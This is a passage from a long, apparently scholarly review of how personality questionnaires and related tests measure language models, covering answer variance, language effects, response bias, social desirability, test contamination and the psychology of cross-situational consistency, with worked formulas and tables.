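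The persona results are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes "misaligned personas" as significantly more variable than the ordinary assistant, but this was true only of the schizophrenia persona, not of the antisocial persona, which fits that description best. A model playing someone with disorganised thinking may vary more because it is playing the part well.

The comparison of conversation histories has a small flaw, because the wording changed along with the history. With history, every prompt after the first began by thanking the model for its response and used shorter instructions. This probably doesn't explain why history had opposite effects in small and large models. More plausibly, the larger models keep their new answers consistent with those already in the conversation, which would be the consistency of discourse that Lin warns against counting as a trait.

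The adapted questionnaires were meant to rule out the objection that answers vary because the questions ask about things a program doesn't have, such as moods or a sex life. Some of the adapted items are close to the originals, but others clearly break the rule for rewordings. "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question", which turns a virtue into a fault. "Prefers work that is routine" became "Performs best on routine tasks", and "I have never gotten into trouble with the law" became "Upholding the law is vital for society". The adapted questionnaires are new tests rather than parallel forms of the old ones, as Tosato and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling them preliminary. This matters little for their purpose, since they compared the steadiness of the answers and not their content. Answers to the new items were no steadier, so the human subject matter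 is probably not the main cause of the variation.

### Whether 0.3 of a point is a lot

Tosato and colleagues put most emphasis on their finding that even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. This finding is based on few models. Llama 3.1 405B was the only model of that size in the temperature-0 tests. The two DeepSeek models, with 671 billion parameters each, appeared only in the reasoning test, which used a temperature of 0.6, so ordinary sampling added to the spread.

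A model that answers 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on that item. Tosato and colleagues warn that answers two or three standard deviations from the average could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour, but three standard deviations here is 0.9, less than one step on the scale. The average across items may hide a few whose answers vary much more.

People's scores on the Big Five traits have standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90 on the same scale, according to figures in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. Those figures measure differences between people, so the 0.3, which measures how much one model differs from itself, is better compared with how much one person's score moves. With a typical standard deviation of about 0.78 and a retest reliability of 0.80, the error in a person's score is 0.78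 × √(1 − 0.80), or about 0.35 points. That error is for a whole trait, which averages eight to ten items, while the model's 0.3 is for single items. For a whole trait, the model's figure would be about 0.1 if the deviations of its items were independent, and at most 0.3, if they all moved together.

A value of 0.3 is not large compared with the human figure. But the human figure also reflects eight weeks of people's lives, whereas for the model at temperature 0 only the order of the questions changed. A fair comparison would need people to fill in shuffled questionnaires on the same day.

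The 0.3 looks larger when compared with the differences between models. The study of personality steering gave the Big Five Inventory to three OpenAI models 20 times each. The table shows the average scores, with the standard deviation over the repeats in brackets. For people, the bracket shows the spread between individuals.

| Respondent | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
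|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.06 (0.12) | 3.78 (0.11) | 4.24 (0.13) | 1.96 (0.20) |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.12 (0.32) | 3.15 (0.28) | 4.27 (0.32) | 1.98 (0.39) |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 (0.17) | 4.69 (0.16) | 3.10 (0.37) | 4.27 (0.18) | 2.11 (0.21) |
| People | 3.98 (0.66) | 3.55 (0.73) | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.66 (0.72) | 3.04 (0.88) |

The three models are 0.03 points apart on agreeableness, and a single run of GPT-4o typically differs from its average by ten times as much. One run of the test is not enough to distinguish the models on that trait. A single run would be more useful for conscientiousness, where GPT-5 stands out, and extraversion, where GPT-3.5-turbo does.

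Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency", but their data don't show this. They did not compare architectures in a way that could isolate the effect, and the spread changed with the size of the model and the persona in the prompt, neither of which requires a new architecture. They themselves attribute the inconsistency to training on varied internet text, which they say produces models able to simulate many personalities. They also acknowledge that they relied entirely on self-reports. The data do support the more modest conclusion that a single questionnaire in a single order is a poor basis for saying how a model would answer any one item.

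*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* reports a much more favorable result, "sufficient reliability", after similar changes to the instructions, item wording, language, and the labels and order of the choices. The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as "sufficient". Nobody has set a limit on how far a model's answers may move before the test counts as unreliable, and that limit should depend on how the tester wants to use the score.

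### Whether reasoning steadies the answers

The evidence on whether reasoning before answering makes a model's answers more consistent looks contradictory. In PERSIST, the spread of answers grew when the GPT-OSS models reasoned with more effort, and it was larger in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude than in the versions that answered directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found instead that reasoning models hardly changed their choices between gambles when the order or framing changed, while conversational models changed theirs a lot.

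These studies measured different things. When a tester varies the wording and also lets chance play a part, the variance of the answers has two sources:

total variance = variance between wordings + average variance within a wording.

A model's answers can differ because its typical answer moves when the wording changes, or because its answers vary even when the wording stays the same. PERSIST tested reasoning at temperature 0.6 with a shuffled order, so its figure includes both kinds of variation. Ge and colleagues ran each version ten times and compared how often the model chose an option under each version, which mostly captures the effect of wording. Reasoning could easily reduce that effect and increase the variation between answers to the same wording.

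Reasoning could make answers vary more from run to run because random draws, like rounding errors on a server, can change the outcome at many more points in a chain of reasoning than in a single digit, and the final digit follows from that reasoning. This would also explain why, in PERSIST, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models gave a higher probability to the digit they chose when they reasoned, even though the digit varied more from run to run. By the time the model writes the digit, random draws have already affected the reasoning that leads to it.

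Consistency also depends on the kind of question. A model can calculate the answer to a choice between gambles and get the same result in any order. The personality item "Is sometimes shy, inhibited" has no answer to calculate, so reasoning produces a justification, which varies between runs.

A third study, on how models fail, uses yet another measure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided a model's error into bias, the part that recurs every time, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. They define error-incoherence as

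variance / (bias² + variance).

The researchers measured the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means that its mistakes have no pattern. They took at least 30 samples per question, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. When Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Open-ended safety questions have no target answer, so the researchers measured how much the answers differed in meaning. These differences also grew as the reasoning got longer. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

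Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its error-incoherence 25%. If its successor has a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.06, the figure rises to 75%, although variance has fallen and total error is a fifth of what it was. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether a failure will look like an accident or like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and the measure is useful for that. It doesn't measure how much an agent's behaviour varies, and it is undefined for personality items, which have no correct answer.

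Hägele and colleagues also found that, for a single question, the longer half of a model's attempts was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy. But when they gave the models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Reasoning that runs long on its own may be a sign that the attempt has run into trouble, in which case the length would not be causing the variation. Averaging several attempts cut the variance as expected, but the researchers note that this is impractical when an agent acts in the world, since it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

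The cleanest test would be to run each of several wordings many times, with reasoning on and off, and report the two variances separately. This is no longer possible on GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons.

### The same questions in another language

Scientific American's *Polyglots Might Have Multiple Personalities* reports a study from Hong Kong in which Chinese students fluent in English appeared to show different traits depending on the language they used. A model whose scores change when the questions are translated is therefore not obviously less consistent than a bilingual person.

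In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers in China gave the 60-item Big Five Inventory-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and the French company Mistral's Le Chat. They tested every model in English and Chinese, and Le Chat in French as well, repeating each test thirty times. Several of the models scored differently in different languages, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026. Thirty repeats are enough to separate a sizeable language effect from noise, but not to separate the effect of Chinese from the effect of one particular Chinese translation. Testing a second, independent translation would make that possible.

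The shift also occurs at temperature 1.0, so it isn't just an effect of near-ties at temperature 0. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o at temperature 1.0 scored higher in Chinese than in English on six of seven measures of stigma about mental illness, by 0.07 to 0.53 points, and about the same on the seventh. The shift is not universal, though. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared the cultural values that models expressed in English and Chinese and found significant differences on two dimensions each for GPT and DeepSeek, but none for most other models and dimensions.

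A model may answer differently in Chinese because it assumes that the person asking is Chinese. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tested this by varying the language of the prompt separately from the background of the person it described. ChatGPT-4o gave the same symptoms a slightly higher depression rating in English (68.2) than in Chinese (66.7). But it rated a Chinese speaker living in China higher (68.6) than an English speaker living in the United States (66.3), so assuming that the person was Chinese should have raised the ratings in Chinese, not lowered them. Language made a much bigger difference to the ratings for recommending a therapist, which were 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese, while the person's background made no detectable difference, so in this case at least, language had an effect of its own.

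The values Claude expresses in ordinary use also vary with the language of the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations, split equally across three Claude models and 20 languages, and used Claude to mark which of 339 values each reply expressed. After adjustments for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may come away more encouraged than someone who asks in Russian. Because the study measured behaviour, it is more relevant to the stranger than a self-report questionnaire. But it is further from a parallel-forms test, because people writing in different languages sent different requests, and the statistical adjustments only partly correct for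 that.

The scorer can also introduce a language effect. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored English and Japanese dialogues for the Big Five traits. It rated emotionally expressive chat as more neurotic in English than in Japanese, but the effect of language varied across conditions. Where the ratings differed, the dialogues themselves may have differed, or Gemini may have applied a different standard to each language.

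Almost all of these studies report changes in averages, which are weak evidence of parallel-forms reliability. If three models score 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 in English and 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 in Chinese, every score is half a point higher in Chinese, but the correlation between the languages is 1. A user choosing between the three would make the same choice in either language. But the half point matters to the stranger, who has one agent and wants to know what it will do, and an English record would mislead anyone about to negotiate in Chinese.

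### Reading traits from inside the model

If inconsistent results come from how the questions are asked, a researcher might try to measure traits without using the model's answers. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) estimates traits from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

To measure extraversion, say, they have the model respond to a set of inputs under three prompts, one that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it and one that is neutral. They average the activations under each. The line from the suppressing average to the promoting average serves as a ruler, and the method finds how far along it the neutral average lies:

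c = (n · p) / (p · p),

where p is the step from the suppressing to the promoting average, and n is the step from the suppressing to the neutral one. Another language model rates the responses under the two extreme prompts from 0 to 100. If the suppressed responses get 20, the promoted ones get 90, and the neutral average lies 60% of the way along, the model's score is 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62.

Ma and colleagues report that these scores were substantially more stable than questionnaire scores when they varied the questionnaire or the role. Some of that stability comes from the procedure, which averages over many inputs and several runs and limits c to between 0 and 1, so the score always stays between the two anchors. The method also still depends on prompts, since the two extreme prompts define what "extraversion" means and it uses a neutral prompt as well. The anchors also depend on the model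 that does the rating. The accompanying theory assumes that trait scores respond almost linearly to small changes in the activations, so it isn't independent evidence that they do. The stranger couldn't use the method on most commercial agents, because outsiders can't access their activations.

Lower variance doesn't by itself make a measure more valid, because scores can be steady without reflecting the intended trait. It doesn't guarantee better reliability either, because a method that steadies the scores may also shrink the differences between models. The activation scores would be more useful than a questionnaire only if models that score high on extraversion also behaved in a more extraverted way in tasks that weren't used to build the measure.

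## Consistent answers that come from the answer format

Researchers often judge a test's reliability from its internal consistency, which doesn't require repeating the test. Cronbach's alpha follows the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of runs, so a long test can have a high alpha even if its items correlate only weakly. With 60 items, an average correlation of 0.24 between items gives an alpha of 0.95. But items can correlate simply because some respondents habitually choose high numbers and others low ones, regardless of the items' content. A high alpha could therefore come from that habit or from a trait.

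### The case that the tests work

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, made an early and careful case that personality tests can work on language models. They gave 18 models the IPIP-NEO, a free Big Five inventory with 60 items per trait, as well as the shorter Big Five Inventory and 11 tests of related traits such as aggression and creativity. Calculating Cronbach's alpha requires respondents who differ, so they gave each model 1,250 different prompts by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. One biography described someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They presented each item separately and used the same 1,250 prompts for every test.

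Models trained further to follow instructions mostly did well. Reliability figures for Google's Flan-PaLM 62B averaged in the mid to high 0.90s, while the alphas of PaLM 62B, which lacks that training, ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The table shows how strongly scores from the two inventories correlated for the same trait and, ignoring the sign, for different traits.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits |
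|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B, no instruction training | 0.00 | 0.02 |

In the better models, scores also correlated with scores on related tests much as they do in people. For example, prompts that produced high agreeableness scores produced low aggression scores. All of these correlations were between self-reports.

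*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* called it the "first scientifically validated" framework of its kind for popular chatbots. The preprint concluded only that the measurements were reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts. The respondents were 1,250 versions of a prompt given to one model, so GPT-4o's high reliability applies to the characters it plays, not to how it differs from other models.

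### Separating a trait from an answer habit

Many personality inventories include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the trait score. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. A worrier agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who agrees with everything agrees with both.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, built a measurement model on this difference. A respondent's answer x to an item is

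x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale) and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for a respondent who leans towards high numbers and negative for one who leans towards low numbers, and ε is noise.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. The mean answer is then F = θ + b on the forward-keyed items and R = 2m − θ + b on the reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting R from F cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait, which gives an estimate of each:

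θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m.

Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Its trait level is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3, the midpoint, and its bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = +1. The table compares it with three other respondents. The last two columns show the neuroticism score each respondent would get from each item alone, with the second item reverse-scored as usual.

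| "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Trait | Bias | Score from first item | Score from second item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 5 | 3 |

The model that answers 4 to both items would score as anxious on a test of items like the first and as calm on a test of items like the second. Whoever chooses the items can therefore determine the model's personality score.

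The same reasoning shows why respondents differ from one another. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation ρ between the two means is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both means rise and fall together and ρ is positive. When trait and bias are unrelated and the noise is negligible, F and R each have a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), and their covariance is Var(b) − Var(θ). So

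ρ = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ)),

and the share of the differences that comes from bias, Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)), equals (1 + ρ)/2.

### Results for 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, counting each as one respondent, and compared them with 20,993 people from an existing dataset. Depending on the trait, the correlation between F and R was between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. Bias therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of the differences between people and 81 to 90% of the differences between models. When the five models that gave every item the same number were excluded, bias still accounted for 78 to 87% of the differences between models.

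The researchers then added 24 questionnaires and choice tasks that measure risk-taking. Across all 29 instruments, the models' answers looked less consistent as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ran from 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would accept as good evidence of a trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and on one choice task alpha was −0.52. Alpha turns negative when a bias is so strong that, after the reverse-keyed items are rescored, respondents who score high on some items score low on others.

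The measurement model predicts this decline. For a long test in which a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average correlation between items is about

r̄ = (Var(θ) + (1 − 2p)² × Var(b)) / (Var(θ) + Var(b) + Var(ε)).

Trait and bias contribute equally to a test score when no items are reverse-keyed, but bias cancels out when half of them are. The models' average correlation was 0.61 on the instruments that were almost entirely forward-keyed. If 85% of the lasting differences came from bias, the correlation on a balanced test would be about 0.09.

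Several checks make it unlikely that the negative correlation is an artifact of the procedure. Meyer and colleagues varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its next-token scores, and whether the scale ran upwards or downwards. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models can misread, but removing the negated items from the personality test barely changed the results.

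Choice tasks have the same problem as questionnaires. In a lottery task, the risky gamble may be option A in one problem and option B in the next. A risk-seeking model would choose A and then B, but a model that prefers the letter B would choose B both times, appearing risk-averse in the first problem and risk-seeking in the second. If "cooperate" was option A in all fifty of the stranger's games, the consistent cooperation could reflect a preference for the letter A. Swapping the labels in half of the games would show whether it does.

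One of the choice tasks, Decisions from Description, can't fully separate the two explanations, however, because the position of the risky option changed together with whether the gambles were about gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as many people do, would pick the same letter throughout and appear biased toward that letter.

Meyer and colleagues want researchers to re-evaluate earlier reliability claims, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. This is reasonable for tests with mostly forward-keyed items, but the IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, so a habit of choosing high or low numbers can't have produced Flan-PaLM's high alphas on it. The two studies are compatible because they compare different respondents. One model can vary its answers sensibly from character to character even though the default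 answers of 56 models differ mainly in how high a number each tends to choose.

### How far the result reaches

The panel consists mostly of small models. Forty-six of the 56 had public weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and half of those had 7.5 billion or fewer. The other ten were proprietary, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4, and the researchers tested them in April and May 2026, before the current generation. Ten models are too few to estimate a separate bias share, but their average bias across the instruments with enough items of both kinds was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models.

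Meyer and colleagues' claim that even the most capable models remain outside the human range depends on whether the models are compared with the human average or with individual people. The average human bias was 0.09, but in an average of thousands of people, those who lean high and those who lean low cancel out. On the personality test, the proprietary models' bias matched the median individual's for agreeableness and conscientiousness and was roughly twice as large for openness and extraversion. That is a lot of bias for a model answering at temperature 0, but many people would have as much.

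Using temperature 0 is a limitation, because a slight preference for 4 over 3 counts as a whole point. The researchers find it implausible that sampling would change the results substantially, because the effects are so large. They are probably right about the overall pattern, but the estimated bias of a particular model near a tie could be quite different under sampling.

A bigger difficulty is that the bias share describes differences between models, which training may remove. Suppose training gives ten models the same agreeableness, 4.2 on a five-point scale, and each model has a bias b between −0.3 and +0.3. F is then 4.2 + b and R is 1.8 + b for every model, so the two means correlate perfectly and the bias share is 100%. Yet all ten models are clearly agreeable, which matters to anyone dealing with them and which the bias share does not show.

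Psychologists have had this problem when testing people. In the Stroop task, people name the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names another colour. The effect replicated in every attempt in a large multi-laboratory project. But an effect that nearly everyone shows can be a poor measure of individual differences, as Hedge, Powell and Sumner explain in *The reliability paradox* (2017).

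Shared traits don't explain Meyer and colleagues' results for the panel as a whole, because most of its models had trait estimates close to the midpoint. Shared traits may well matter for stronger models. In the study of personality steering described earlier, GPT-4o averaged 4.27 for agreeableness on the Big Five Inventory. The agreeableness scale has five forward-keyed items and four reverse-keyed ones, so a model that answered 5 to everything would score only 3.2. GPT-4o must therefore have responded to the content of the items, though not necessarily because of agreeableness.

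Meyer and colleagues' claim that the profiles are "not properties of the models themselves" also goes too far. Their own analysis found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, at least within one inventory or one type of instrument. A stable tendency to choose high numbers, or the second of two options, is a disposition, though not the one the test is meant to measure. It could matter to the stranger, whose offer may appear in a list of three. But the bias was less consistent between questionnaires and choice tasks, so a questionnaire is a poor way to predict which position in the list is best.

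There is also no standard correction, because the direction of the bias varies between models. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that three older models leaned towards agreement. Their measure, F + R − 6, is twice the b of Meyer and colleagues, so on that scale the bias is 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Among the 56 newer models, some leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

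Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a bias towards the word "no". Five models classified passages, mostly from legal texts, first by choosing between two named options and then by answering yes-or-no questions. In English, the "no" answers increased even when the question was "Do you disagree?", where "no" means agreement. However, Braun's counts suggest that the models instead tended to reject whatever statement the question contained. GPT-4o chose the first named option 2,129 times, so a consistent model would have answered "no" 2,129 times when asked whether it disagreed with that option. GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than their earlier choices implied.

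### When every trait becomes "good"

Balanced keying cancels a preference for high numbers but not a preference for flattering answers. A model that favors flattering answers agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things", as a calm respondent would. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts this preference as part of the trait. The 10 to 19% of differences that remain after removing bias may therefore include some social desirability, which would leave even less for the traits the questionnaire is meant to measure.

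In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha and colleagues (2024) varied how many Big Five questions a model received. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.20 human standard deviations, or roughly one point on a five-point scale, and Llama 3's shifted by 0.98.

If models mainly choose answers that sound good, their scores on different traits should correlate strongly. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 244 models from 49 families. Four of the Big Five traits correlated at 0.92 or more, so a model's score on one of them predicts about 85% of the variance in another. Comparisons of models before and after instruction training suggested that it moved scores towards the desirable end. The Big Five items written for people didn't adequately describe language models, but items adapted for models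 could, so the strong correlations can't be explained simply by questions about human experiences such as parties and moods.

Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in the scores. Similarly, *AI Psychometrics* had earlier described the Big Five profiles of six English-language models as "surprisingly homogeneous", and Meyer and colleagues found that models differ little in trait once bias is removed. Big Five scores are therefore little help in choosing among models. They could still describe what the models have in common, provided that models that score high on agreeableness also behave agreeably.

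Alpha can't detect this kind of collapse, because items that all measure "sounds good" correlate just as well as items that all measure conscientiousness. Sühr and colleagues showed this by having language models answer the Big Five Inventory-2 as 100 assigned characters. The alphas ran from 0.70 to 0.94, which most researchers would call acceptable to excellent. But when they tested whether the items grouped into traits as the inventory assumes, the fit was poor for every model. Human answers also fit the simplest version of this structure poorly, but they came close to the accepted standard once the researchers allowed for narrower sub-traits and a general tendency to agree. The same analysis produced no solution for the language models.

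Forced-choice questions may reduce socially desirable responding. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs statements about different traits that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated as about equally desirable. The respondent marks on a seven-point scale which statement describes it better, so neither answer should look more desirable than the other. But the format can introduce position bias. A model that favours the right-hand statement will score high on whatever traits appear there, unless each trait appears equally often on both sides.

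Models do differ in ways that an answer habit can't explain. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting, moral or masculine each word seemed. They divided the variation in ratings into a part shared by all models for a given word, a part due to each model's general tendency to rate high or low, a part specific to each combination of model and word, and noise. The part specific to model and word made up 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its gender association. A model's peculiarities on one quality could also be predicted from its peculiarities on the other thirteen, and its own ratings predicted them better than another model's did.

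This is better evidence of individuality than a personality score, because each model rated every word five times at temperature 1 and the analysis removed noise and general bias. But a tendency to rate certain words as unusually exciting is very different from caution with money or loyalty to a partner. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behaviour. A score can predict something without being a pure measure of its trait, and some evidence, covered later, suggests that a risk survey predicts the advice a model gives.

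### Questionnaires in the training data

A model can also answer consistently because it learned the test during training. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 21 models on four questionnaires covering personality, values, moral concerns and dark traits. They asked the models to recite items, fill in a missing keyword, name the trait an item measures, score the answer options and pick the answer that would produce a given score.

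| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the missing keyword (share correct) | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Name the trait (1 is perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Score the options (average error in points) | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Hit a target score (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.11 |

On the Big Five Inventory, GPT-5 hit every target score exactly. Recitation went badly, partly because some models refused on copyright grounds.

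A model that understands English can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion, and work out which answer an extravert would give, without having seen the inventory, so only some of these results are evidence of memory. Filling in missing keywords is stronger evidence, because a sentence such as "I see myself as someone who is ___" gives almost no clue to the word "reserved". GPT-5 supplied the right keyword for 82% of the Big Five Inventory's items, and GPT-4o did so for 34%.

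Han and colleagues told the models which score to aim for, so their study shows that models can adjust their answers, not that they do so in an ordinary test. But familiarity with a test could by itself make answers more coherent. A model trained on many explanations of neuroticism may rate worrying and keeping cool as opposites, however it behaves elsewhere. This would be another reason why Meyer and colleagues found less bias on the personality test (0.30 on average) than on the risk instruments (0.51), which they suggest are probably rarer in training data. It also makes the lower bias of proprietary models harder to interpret, since those models may have developed steadier traits or may only be more familiar with the questionnaires.

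Writing new items would prevent recitation, but a capable model would still identify what most of them measure. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is agreeable therefore needs to watch it do a task whose purpose isn't obvious, such as settling a disputed invoice with a difficult customer.

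## What psychology found about people across situations

Psychologists have set people tasks of this kind for about a century, and many of the concepts that researchers now apply to models come from the dispute over the results. The largest early project was the Character Education Inquiry, led by Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, which published *Studies in Deceit* in 1928. The project tested whether schoolchildren have a general trait of honesty by giving them chances to cheat, lie and steal in settings that didn't look like tests of honesty.

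Fairchild's (2006) doctoral dissertation describes how the inquiry's tests worked. In one, the researchers collected a vocabulary test, copied each child's answers, then returned the originals with an answer key and let the children mark their own work unsupervised. They counted any improved answer as cheating. In another, each child got a box of puzzles containing a dime that seemed to belong to a different puzzle, and later returned the box to a pile at the front of the room. The researchers had numbered the boxes, so they knew who had kept the dime. The full set included 22 chances to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework, along with 46 questions that a child could answer falsely and three chances to steal.

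Keeping the dime was only weakly related to changing answers. If honesty were one broad trait, mostly the same children would have done both. Later writers usually put the average correlation between two honesty tests at a little over 0.2. If half the children cheat in each of two situations and the correlation is 0.2, a child who cheated in one has a 60% chance of cheating in the other, compared with 40% for a child who didn't. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not an "inner entity" but "a function of the situation" (quoted in the philosopher John Doris's *Character and Consistency*). They claimed to have measured deception only in the types of situation they studied.

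Theodore Newcomb found much the same a year later in a study of introversion and extraversion among "problem boys". The study used daily records of behavior, such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table or played alone. The psychologist Walter Mischel's review *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* reports that the average correlation across situations was about 0.14, and that the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to change fields.

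### Mischel's 0.30

In 1968 Mischel brought decades of such findings together in *Personality and Assessment* and started what psychologists call the person-situation debate. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, gives the usual form of the central claim, that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceed 0.30, or 0.40 at most. It credits this claim to Mischel and to later work by Richard Nisbett. A correlation of 0.30 means that a personality score accounts for 9% of the variance in the behaviour.

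Mischel concluded that the usual conception of broad traits was "untenable". As Doris reconstructs the argument, broad traits require people to behave with substantial consistency, and nobody had demonstrated that consistency. Mischel still held that experience and genetic make-up "result in vast individual differences among people".

The 0.30 figure summarises what researchers had found, and a better measure could in principle exceed it. A lower correlation can still be useful. *Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 studies of cheating and found that people who scored higher on a trait called Honesty-Humility tended to behave less dishonestly. So a questionnaire can provide some information about honesty, even though a child's behaviour with the dime is a weak predictor of the same child's behaviour with the answer key.

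### Averages predict better than single acts

In *The Stability of Behavior* (1979), Seymour Epstein replied that Mischel's critics and supporters had been correlating the wrong things. A single act, like a single item on a questionnaire, depends on mood, luck and the details of the moment as well as on the person. Epstein collected records of people's feelings and behaviour over many days and showed that one day predicted another poorly, but averages over many days predicted each other well.

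The Spearman-Brown formula shows how much averaging over situations raises the correlation. If people's acts in any two situations correlate at 0.2, about the level of the honesty tests, an average over ten situations will correlate at 0.71 with an average over ten others. With fifty situations in each average, the correlation will be 0.93. A tendency that is barely detectable in a pair of acts can therefore produce large and lasting differences between people over a year.

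The calculation assumes that each act comes from a different situation. Mischel and Philip Peake objected in 1982 that averaging over occasions of the same kind shows only that behaviour is stable over time. If a student hands in every essay on time for a whole term, the average will predict the next term's essays well, but it doesn't show that the student keeps a tidy room.

The difference between the two kinds of average is easy to calculate. Set the variance of single acts between people at 1. Suppose that 0.2 of it comes from a broad trait that people carry everywhere, 0.4 from the way each person typically acts in one particular situation, and 0.4 from chance. Two acts then correlate at 0.6 if they occur in the same situation and at 0.2 if they don't. An average of k acts predicts a single act in a new situation with a correlation of

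0.2 / √(0.2 + 0.8/k) if the k acts come from different situations, and

0.2 / √(0.6 + 0.4/k) if they all come from one.

| Acts in the record | Different situations: correlation with a second such record | Different situations: correlation with one act in a new situation | One situation: correlation with a second such record | One situation: correlation with one act in a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
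| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

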